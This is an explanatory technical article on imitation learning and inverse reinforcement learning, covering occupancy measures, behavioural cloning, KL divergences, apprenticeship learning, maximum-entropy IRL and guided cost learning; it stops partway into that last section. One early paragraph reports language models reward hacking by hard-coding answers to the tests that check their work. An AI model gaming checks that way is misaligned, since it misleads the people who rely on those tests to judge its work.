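# Adversarial imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning: the objectives behind GAIL, AIRL and related methods, and why they are hard to optimise

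## Learning from demonstrations: the basic problem

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train one agent, the *learner*, to perform a task from recordings of another agent, the *expert*, performing it. The expert may be a human driver, for example, or an existing control program. The recordings, or *demonstrations*, list the situations the expert met and the action it took in each. Often the learner also has a simulator in which it can act and observe the results. It receives no reward, which would be a score for how well it does. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, add the condition that the learner cannot get more data from the expert during training.

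An engineer can use demonstrations to look for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that behaves as the expert does, or for a *reward function*, a score for each situation and action, that explains why the expert behaves that way. Finding such a reward is called *inverse reinforcement learning* because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward and produces behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats copying the policy directly and learning a reward first as the two main strategies for imitation. A reward is harder to determine than a policy. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many rewards fit the same demonstrations, and some of them differ only in what they recommend in states that the expert never reached.

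The problem matters for AI because people can often show what they want more easily than they can write it down. Gleave and Toyer note that even inserting a peg from camera images requires a non-trivial reward function. If developers write a rough substitute, a model can score well on it by cheating. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects recent cases of language models doing this, for example by hard-coding answers to the automated tests that check their work.

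### Markov decision processes and expected return

Nearly all the methods here model the task as a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a distribution $p_0(s)$ over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The process also has a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Imitation learning uses the same setup, except that $r$ is unknown.

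A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a *trajectory* $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, with probability

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The learner controls only the $\pi$ factors in this product. The others belong to the environment, and the learner may not know them.

The *expected return* of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later steps counting for less:

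$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 after ten steps adds $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$ to the return. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as a rough effective length for the task. The *imitation gap* is $J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)$, the expert's expected return minus the learner's. The goal is to make this gap small under a reward the learner never observes.

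### The occupancy measure

A policy is an awkward object to compare with a set of recordings, because its consequences unfold over time. The *occupancy measure* removes time from the picture. For each pair of state and action, it gives the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

The entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Some papers, including *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025), multiply them by $1-\gamma$ so that they add up to 1 and form a probability distribution. This normalised version is needed to compare distributions.

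Expected return becomes very simple in these terms. Write the expectation as a sum over states and actions at each time step, then swap the order of the sums:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \gamma^t\sum_{s,a}\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a\mid\pi)\,r(s,a) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The right-hand side is an inner product, since it multiplies each visit count by the reward for that pair and adds the results. The imitation gap therefore equals the inner product of $r$ with $\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi$. If the learner matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly, the gap is zero for any reward, so the learner doesn't need to know the true one. Much of adversarial imitation learning relies on this fact.

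For example, suppose an agent starts at Home, where at each step it moves to Away with probability one half and otherwise stays, and that it never leaves Away. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted number of visits to Home is $1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + \dots = 1/0.55 \approx 1.82$, which splits into 0.91 for "move" and 0.91 for "stay". Discounted visits to Away make up the remaining 8.18 of the total of 10. If the reward is 1 for each step at Away and 0 for each step at Home, the expected return is 8.18. Dividing the "move" entry by the total for Home recovers the policy's probability of moving, $0.91/1.82 = 0.5$.

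That last step works in general. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that every valid occupancy measure belongs to the policy

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')},$$

and that policies and valid occupancy measures therefore correspond one to one. "Valid" means that the entries are non-negative and that the flow balances: for each state, the total of its entries must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere,

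$$\sum_a\rho(s,a) = p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

*Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes that, for tasks of fixed length, the correspondence between policies and occupancy measures is not exactly one-to-one. In a state that the policy never visits, the formula for recovering the policy divides zero by zero, and the choice of action there doesn't affect the occupancy measure. Two policies can therefore share an occupancy measure but differ in states that neither visits. This difference is harmless for imitation in the same environment but can matter if the environment later changes.

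The balance equations are linear, so the valid occupancy measures form a convex set, meaning the average of two valid measures is also valid. Syed and colleagues use this to replace a random mixture of several policies with one ordinary policy that earns the same return. Maximising a known reward over this set is a linear program. This advantage is lost with neural networks because, as Milosevic and Scherf stress, the map from a policy's parameters to its occupancy measure is highly non-convex.

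### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

The most direct way to imitate ignores all of this structure. *Behavioural cloning* treats the demonstrations as a supervised-learning dataset, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label. Training then looks for the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability:

$$\max_\pi \sum_i \log\pi(a_i\mid s_i).$$

Behavioural cloning requires neither a simulator nor a reward, and any standard classifier or regression model will do.

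Its weakness is that the learner trains on states the expert visited but must then act in the states it reaches itself. This mismatch is called *covariate shift*. If a car drifts slightly towards the kerb, it encounters a view that rarely appears in recordings of careful driving, so its next action is less reliable and it may drift further.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound, which comes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. If the learner chooses wrongly with probability $\epsilon$ on average over the expert's states, and the cost of each step is at most 1, then over $T$ steps the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. The bound is quadratic in $T$ because the learner has a chance of roughly $\epsilon$ of making its first mistake at each of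 the $T$ steps, and that mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, of which there may be nearly $T$.

Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the growth is easy to compute. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it, and errs with probability $\epsilon$ when that previous item is correct. At run time it has only its own earlier outputs to go on, and the expected number of mistakes in $T$ items is

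$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about 0.52 mistakes in 10 items and about 29 in 100, so a sequence ten times as long has about 55 times as many mistakes. If the model had always received correct inputs, the figures would have been 0.1 and 1.

The same is true in the discounted setting. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) derives a bound on the imitation gap proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound a hundred times larger for the same training error.

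*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the squared term, even one that can query the expert during training. It attributes the term to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake. Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, which runs the learner, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. Its error grows only linearly with $T$ if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes with little loss. Newer analyses, such as *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), make cloning itself look better, and are discussed later with the other guarantees. The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and in many tasks small errors do little harm.

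DAgger needs an expert who can answer queries during training. A learner with only recordings of the expert and a simulator can instead run its own policy, see which states it reaches, and compare whole stretches of behaviour with the expert's. Ho and Ermon argue that inverse reinforcement learning avoids compounding error because it ranks entire trajectories instead of fitting single decisions. This approach needs a great deal of simulated experience.

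### A two-action example, and ways to measure a difference

Comparing behaviour requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and many of the methods differ in the measure they use. The running example has one state and one decision, after which the episode ends, so errors cannot compound. The expert picks action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time. The occupancy measure is then the pair (0.8, 0.2), and the expected return is $0.8\,r(A)+0.2\,r(B)$.

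Even this small case raises a difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning. An agent that only maximises reward would always pick whichever of A and B had the higher reward. If the rewards were equal, an 80/20 split would be optimal, but so would any other split. Finding a reward that explains the 80/20 split in particular therefore requires an assumption about why the expert randomises, and the usual one is that the expert values randomness in itself.

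*Entropy* measures that randomness. For a distribution $p$ it is $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The expert's entropy is $-0.8\log 0.8-0.2\log 0.2\approx 0.500$. With two actions, entropy reaches its maximum of $\log 2\approx 0.693$ when both are equally likely, and it is zero when the same action is always chosen.

*Causal entropy* extends this to a policy that acts over time. It adds up the entropy of each choice, given the state the agent has reached, and discounts later choices:

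$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

An agent that faced the 80/20 choice at every step forever, with $\gamma=0.9$, would have a causal entropy of $0.500/0.1 = 5.00$. Causal entropy excludes randomness in the environment, and Gleave and Toyer explain why it should. Suppose one action leads to a fixed outcome and another to a coin flip. A policy that always takes the coin flip has zero causal entropy because its choice never varies, but its trajectories have an entropy of 0.693. A learner rewarded for trajectory entropy would therefore tend to favour actions just because their outcomes are random.

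The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* from $p$ to $q$ is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it changes if they swap places. *Forward KL* runs from expert to learner and averages over the expert's behaviour. *Reverse KL* runs from learner to expert and averages over the learner's. For a learner that picks A and B equally often,

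$$\text{forward: } 0.8\log\tfrac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\log\tfrac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.193,$$

$$\text{reverse: } 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.8}+0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.2}\approx 0.223.$$

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is symmetric in the two distributions. It averages the KL divergences from each distribution to their equal mixture, here (0.65, 0.35), which gives $\tfrac12(0.054+0.047)\approx 0.051$. It never exceeds $\log 2$. All three measures belong to the family of f-divergences.

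| Learner's chance of picking A | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.193 | 0.223 | 0.051 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.223 | 0.075 |

The measures give different results in the bottom row. A learner that never picks B has an infinite forward KL, because the expert sometimes picks B, but its reverse KL is exactly the same as the coin-flipper's. *f-GAIL* (2020) attributes this difference to the weights, since forward KL weights each discrepancy by how often the expert takes the action, while reverse KL weights it by how often the learner does.

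All three measures have the same minimum when the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, but their minima can differ when it cannot. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and the learner can only produce one cluster of steering angles, minimising forward KL spreads that cluster across both routes and may put its centre on the obstacle. Minimising reverse KL tends to place the cluster on one side. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) argues for reverse KL for this reason.

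Behavioural cloning also fits this scheme. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) writes its objective as the forward KL between the expert's and the learner's action distributions, averaged over the expert's states. In the two-action example, the coin-flipping learner has an average cloning loss of $\log 2\approx 0.693$, which is the expert's entropy of 0.500 plus the forward KL of 0.193. Training can remove only the KL term, which falls to zero when the learner chooses the expert's preferred action 80% of the time, as the expert does.

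### Min-max and bilevel problems

Two kinds of optimisation problem recur in the methods that follow. The first is the *min-max problem*, in which one variable is chosen to minimise a quantity and another to maximise it, so the best choice of each depends on the other. In adversarial imitation learning, the quantity is how well a reward function distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Training adjusts the reward function to increase this quantity and the learner's policy to reduce it.

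A *bilevel problem* places one optimisation inside another. The inner problem has its own objective, and its solution changes with the outer choice and in turn affects the outer objective. The simplest form of inverse reinforcement learning has this structure. It proposes a reward, trains a policy on it, compares that policy with the demonstrations, and revises the reward. Each revision requires another full round of reinforcement learning.

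## Feature matching and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise all the rewards that make an expert's policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that a vector $R$ with one entry per state describes it. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for an agent that takes action $a$ everywhere. The expert's expected return from each state satisfies $V = R+\gamma P_\pi V$, so $V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better next states on average, which means

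$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

These are linear inequalities in $R$, and many vectors satisfy them. $R=0$ satisfies them for any policy (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Every policy is equally good when all rewards are zero, so a zero reward is consistent with whatever the expert did. A reward that is the same in every state has the same problem.

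Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. As a heuristic, they choose the reward that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives, among those that fit, which a linear program can find. This works if the expert's policy is clearly the best one for some reward. It doesn't help with the 80/20 expert in the two-action example, because that policy fits only when both actions have equal rewards, and then every other policy does just as well. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) make the same objection to a later method that also looks for a clear margin, and they say the failure is common when the demonstrations are imperfect.

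### Apprenticeship learning as a min-max problem

It is possible to sidestep degeneracy by giving up on the expert's reward and looking for a policy that does nearly as well as the expert whatever that reward was. Given a class of candidate rewards $\mathcal R$, the problem becomes

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\big[J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return under reward $r$. The inner maximisation finds the reward under which the learner falls furthest behind the expert. If even that gap is small, the gap under the true reward is small too, provided the true reward belongs to $\mathcal R$. The zero reward does no harm here, since its gap is always zero and any reward that exposes a difference beats it. The class does need a bound on its size, because multiplying a reward by ten multiplies the gap by ten.

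Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with linear rewards $r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$. Here $\phi$ is a list of $k$ known *features*, such as whether a car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car, and the weights $w$ are unknown. The expected return is then linear as well:

$$J(\pi)=w\cdot\mu(\pi),\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

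The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average. Writing $\mu_E$ for the expert's, the gap is $w\cdot(\mu_E-\mu(\pi))$. If $w$ has length at most 1, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that this product is at most $\|\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\|_2$, and it reaches that value when $w$ points in the direction of $\mu_E-\mu(\pi)$. The inner maximum therefore has a closed form, and what remains is

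$$\min_\pi\|\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\|_2.$$

This is called *feature matching*. If there is one feature for each state-action pair, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 elsewhere, then $\mu(\pi)$ is the occupancy measure.

Abbeel and Ng solve the problem by building up a collection of policies. In each round, their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin. It then runs ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward those weights define, adds the resulting policy to the collection, and stops once the margin is below a tolerance $\epsilon$. Finding the weights is the same problem a support vector machine solves when it separates one labelled point, here the expert, from a set of others. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the policies found so far, and the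 next policy as one trained to be classified as the expert.

A simpler version of the algorithm, the projection method, keeps track of the closest mixture found so far and sets $w$ to the difference between $\mu_E$ and that mixture. It solves the two-action example in two rounds. With one feature for A and one for B, the expert's feature expectations are (0.8, 0.2). Suppose the first policy always picks A, so its feature expectations are (1, 0). The weights are then $(-0.2, 0.2)$, and the best policy for them always picks B, which gives (0, 1). The expert lies on the line between these two policies, so using "always A" in 80% of episodes and "always B" in 20% matches it exactly, even though the only reward the learner trained on was higher for B than for A. Abbeel and Ng state that their method need not recover the expert's reward and that their guarantee covers only performance.

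The guarantee has two parts. The number of rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon},$$

and about $\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ demonstrations suffice to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's return with probability $1-\delta$. If no weighting of the features reproduces the true reward exactly, the loss grows in proportion to the largest error. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which 30% of moves went in a random direction. The features marked 64 square regions, only a few of which carried any reward. Both versions of the algorithm converged at similar speeds, with the projection method slightly ahead.

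Matching the expert also means matching the expert's faults. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, change the class of rewards to avoid this. They require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1, so that each reward is a convex combination of the features. This builds in the prior knowledge that more of each feature is good. The problem becomes a zero-sum game with value

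$$v^*=\max_\pi\min_w\,w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\big),$$

where the maximisation ranges over mixtures of policies. The inner minimum puts all the weight on the feature where the learner lags furthest behind the expert, or leads by least.

The value of this game is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value is the same if the learner chooses after seeing $w$, and the best policy for a known reward does at least as well as the expert. The value can be positive. In the two-action example, if the only feature is 1 for A and 0 for B, the learner should always pick A, which beats the expert's 0.8 by 0.2. The drawback is that the learner will also depart from the expert if the designer got the sign of a feature wrong.

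Syed and Schapire's algorithm keeps a weight for each of the $k$ features, computes a near-optimal policy for the current weights, and then shrinks the weights of features on which that policy does well relative to the expert. After many rounds, it returns an equal mixture of all the policies found. The number of rounds needed grows with $\ln k$, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with $k\ln k$. The algorithm can also run without an expert by setting $\mu_E=0$, in which case it finds the policy with the best worst-case return.

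### Choosing among the policies that match

Several policies usually match the expert's feature expectations. If the expert faces the 80/20 choice at every step forever, with $\gamma=0.9$, its feature expectations are 8 for A and 2 for B. A learner can match them by picking A with probability 0.8 at each step, or by making the 80/20 choice once at the start and repeating that action forever. The linear reward gives both learners the same expected return.

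Ziebart and his co-authors settle the choice with the *principle of maximum entropy*, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes introduced in 1957. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the known constraints, because it adds the fewest assumptions beyond them. In the repeated choice, the learner that randomises at every step has a causal entropy of 5.00, while the learner that decides once has 0.500 because its first action fixes all the others.

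*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) also justifies the principle in terms of prediction. Suppose a forecaster's loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to each action. If an opponent can choose the true behaviour from everything that matches the features, the maximum-causal-entropy policy is the forecast with the smallest worst-case loss. More recently, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the principle to models of very large populations of interacting agents, with long-run average rewards in place of discounted sums.

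The formal problem is

$$\max_\pi\,H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mu(\pi)=\mu_E.$$

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to attach a multiplier to it. With one multiplier $\theta_i$ for each feature, the *Lagrangian* is

$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta)=H(\pi)+\theta\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\big).$$

For a fixed $\theta$ the term $\theta\cdot\mu_E$ is a constant, so maximising over policies means maximising $\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)+H(\pi)$. But $\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)$ is just the expected return under the reward $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$. The multipliers are therefore reward weights, even though the original problem contained no reward. The learner's policy is the soft-optimal policy for $r_\theta$, the one that maximises expected return plus causal entropy. The dual problem then chooses the weights:

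$$\min_\theta\,g(\theta),\qquad g(\theta)=\max_\pi\big[J_{r_\theta}(\pi)+H(\pi)\big]-J_{r_\theta}(\pi_E).$$

This problem differs from the apprenticeship problem only in its reversed sign, the entropy term and the order of the two optimisations. The entropy term makes the optimal policy for each reward unique in every state the agent can reach, and it allows an 80/20 split between two options to be optimal even when their rewards are unequal.

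Ziebart and colleagues call the constrained problem convex, but Gleave and Toyer warn that it is not convex in the policy's step-by-step probabilities. In their 2010 paper, Ziebart and colleagues instead use the probability of a whole sequence of actions given the states revealed so far, which is a product of the step-by-step probabilities. In these variables, the entropy is concave and the constraints are linear. The dual then has the same solution as the original problem if some policy matches the features while giving every action a positive probability. An expert who always picks A breaks this condition. Matching that expert would require an infinite reward difference between A and B, so the weights keep growing unless the method tolerates a small mismatch or penalises large weights.

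### The soft value recursion

Evaluating $g(\theta)$ requires the soft-optimal policy, and a calculation that runs backwards from the end of the task finds it. At the last step, in state $s$, the policy must maximise

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\big[r(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

with probabilities that sum to 1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals $r(s,a)$ plus a constant, so each action's probability is proportional to $e^{r(s,a)}$. Putting this back into the sum gives the maximum, $\log\sum_a e^{r(s,a)}$. One step earlier, each action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and the same argument applies. The result is *soft value iteration*:

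$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

Ordinary value iteration, the standard way to solve a Markov decision process with a known reward, has the same form but uses $V(s)=\max_aQ(s,a)$. The log of a sum of exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum. If A is worth $\ln 4\approx1.386$ and B is worth 0, the maximum is 1.386 and the soft value is $\ln(4+1)\approx1.609$. The soft-optimal policy picks A with probability $4/5$, so its expected reward is 1.109, and its entropy of 0.500 accounts for the rest of the soft value. Doubling both rewards would raise the probability of A to $16/17$, so the size of the reward controls how random the policy is. For tasks that never end, Gleave and Toyer note that repeating the recursion converges to a unique solution whenever $\gamma<1$.

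The soft value of a state includes the entropy of the choices still to come. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) illustrate why this matters with three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model that scores each first move by the ordinary value of the best route that follows gives the shared stretch a probability of one half, so the routes get probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. In the soft recursion, the shared stretch is worth $\log 2$ more because it leaves a choice between two routes. Its probability rises to two thirds, and each route has a probability of one third.

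### Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood

The same reward weights come out of a more familiar statistical procedure. Suppose the expert really does follow the soft-optimal policy for some $r_\theta$, and choose the $\theta$ that makes the recorded actions most probable. Each recorded action contributes $\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)=Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)-V_\theta(s_t)$. Discounting and adding these up along a trajectory, and replacing $Q$ with the reward plus the discounted next value, makes nearly all the $V$ terms cancel. Averaged over the expert's behaviour, what remains is

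$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

The expected soft value of the starting state is the largest achievable sum of return and entropy, so $L(\theta)=-g(\theta)$, and maximising the likelihood is the same problem as minimising the dual. The cancellation requires next states to occur in the data at the frequencies given by the true transition probabilities. Gleave and Toyer point out that this holds only approximately with finitely many demonstrations.

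The gradient is simple. Differentiating $V_\theta(s_0)$ through the recursion gives the expected features of the soft-optimal policy, so

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mu_E-\mu(\pi_\theta),$$

the expert's features minus the learner's. If the expert collects more of a feature than the learner, its weight goes up. When the gradient reaches zero, the features match.

In the two-action example, start with both rewards at zero. The soft-optimal policy picks each action half the time, so the gradient for A's reward is $0.8-0.5=0.3$ and the gradient for B's is $0.2-0.5=-0.3$. A step of size 1 makes the rewards 0.3 and $-0.3$. The learner now picks A with probability 0.646, and the next gradient for A is 0.154. The steps keep shrinking until the learner picks A 80% of the time, which requires

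$$\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=0.8,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(A)-r(B)=\ln4\approx1.39.$$

The data determine only the difference between the two rewards, because adding the same number to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. Zero reward no longer explains the data, because under this model it predicts a 50/50 split. In longer tasks, a larger family of changes to the reward, called reward shaping, also leaves the policy unchanged. The section on AIRL discusses what can still be recovered in that case.

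During this fit, $g(\theta)$ falls from 0.693 to 0.500, just as the loss of behavioural cloning does, because the two methods are equivalent when there is only one decision. They differ in longer tasks because the maximum-entropy learner can't adjust its action in each state separately. Its whole policy must be soft-optimal for one reward, and that reward also determines what it does in states missing from the demonstrations.

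The likelihood view also allows rewards that are not linear in the features, such as neural networks. The gradient keeps its form, with $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ in place of $\phi$:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The argument from matched features and maximum entropy no longer applies to such rewards, but Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

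In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal version on the task of hovering a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately noisy demonstrations of 100 steps each. A margin-based method did badly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The maximum-causal-entropy method treated the noise as randomness in the expert's choices, and the best controller for its learned cost outperformed the demonstrations. This improvement depends on the true cost being a quadratic function that the features could represent.

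### Entropy over trajectories and the RiskyPath example

The 2008 paper had applied maximum entropy to whole trajectories. If actions have certain outcomes, choosing the trajectory distribution with the highest entropy that matches the expert's features gives

$$p(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,e^{R_\theta(\tau)},$$

where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward. The *partition function* $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}$ over all possible trajectories, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e\approx2.7$ times as likely. With certain outcomes and a single starting state, Gleave and Toyer show that this is the same distribution that soft value iteration produces, and that $\log Z(\theta)$ is the soft value of the starting state.

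Road networks fit the assumption well. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 states and learned the preferences of 25 taxi drivers from GPS records covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%. The best competing inverse reinforcement learning model reached 77.7%, so the improvement over it was small, though statistically significant.

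Random transitions cause trouble. The exact trajectory distribution becomes intractable, so the 2008 paper assumes that this randomness has little effect on behaviour and uses the approximation

$$p(\tau)\approx\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,e^{R_\theta(\tau)}\prod_tP(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The formula weights each outcome by both its probability and the exponential of its reward, as if the agent had some control over chance events. Unlike causal entropy, entropy over trajectories also includes the environment's randomness, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy".

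Gleave and Toyer show the effect with RiskyPath, an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. An agent at $s_0$ can take a sure route through $s_1$ to a goal $s_2$, or a shortcut that leads directly to the goal with probability 0.5 and to a bad state $s_3$ otherwise. The goal is worth 1 and the bad state $-100$, so the shortcut is worth $-49.5$ on average. The agent receives each reward once, on entering the state, and $\gamma=0.2$, so the extra step on the sure route heavily discounts the goal's reward.

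| Trajectory | Weight in the approximation | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sure route to the goal | $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ | 47% |
| Shortcut, lucky | $\tfrac12e^{1}\approx1.36$ | 53% |
| Shortcut, unlucky | $\tfrac12e^{-100}\approx0$ | 0% |

No policy could produce these probabilities, because the shortcut is equally likely to turn out lucky or unlucky. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the model lets the agent choose the lucky outcome for a penalty of $\log2\approx0.69$. An agent that took the shortcut with the model's probability of 0.53 would have an expected return of about $-26$. Even at $\gamma=0.9$, the model gives the shortcut a 36% chance. Soft value iteration avoids this problem because it averages over outcomes before it exponentiates. At $\gamma=0.2$, it compares 0.2 for the sure route with $-49.5$ for the shortcut, and takes the shortcut with a probability of around $10^{-22}$.

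The error carries over to the inferred rewards. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and the expert chooses the sure route 99% of the time, with its rare shortcuts ending well and badly equally often. If only $s_2$ and $s_3$ can carry reward, the approximation's best fit gives both the same value, about $-46$, because under the approximation an even split between good and bad outcomes implies that the expert is indifferent between them. Under maximum causal entropy, the same data are consistent with a goal worth 1 and a bad state worth about $-8.4$. Other pairs of values fit equally well, because one choice between two routes can't determine two rewards.

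### The cost of solving the inner problem

Each gradient step in maximum-causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses soft value iteration to find the policy for the current reward, then a forward pass to compute how often that policy visits each state and action. It then updates the reward weights using the difference between the demonstrations' average features and the policy's. The update changes the reward, so the next step has to repeat the whole calculation. This is practical when the states fit in a table and the transition probabilities are known, as on the Pittsburgh road map. A robot with continuous joint angles and unknown dynamics has no such table, so each step would need a complete run of reinforcement learning in a simulator. Gleave and Toyer describe computing even one such policy as extremely computationally intensive.

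Apprenticeship learning has the same problem, because every round needs a near-optimal policy for a new reward. Syed and Schapire reduced the number of rounds, but with 64 features, their bound still requires about 17,000 to guarantee that the learner falls short of the expert by no more than a tenth of the largest possible return. That is a worst case, and Abbeel and Ng's convergence plots for their own algorithms cover only 30 rounds, but even 30 full training runs are a lot when each one takes days. Later single-loop algorithms improve the policy only slightly between reward updates. Each update then takes little computation, but the learner's features in the gradient come from a policy that is not yet soft-optimal.

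## Guided cost learning: estimating the partition function by sampling

*Guided cost learning* is a single-loop algorithm that corrects for the unfinished policy by giving some of its trajectories more weight than others. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, designed it for robot arms with unknown dynamics and neural-network rewards. It starts from the maximum-entropy model of whole trajectories, $p_\theta(\tau)=e^{R_\theta(\tau)}/Z(\theta)$, and looks for the reward that makes the $N$ demonstrations most probable:

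$$\max_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R_\theta(\tau_i)-\log Z(\theta).$$

The first term needs only the demonstrations. The second needs the partition function $Z(\theta)$, a sum over every possible trajectory.

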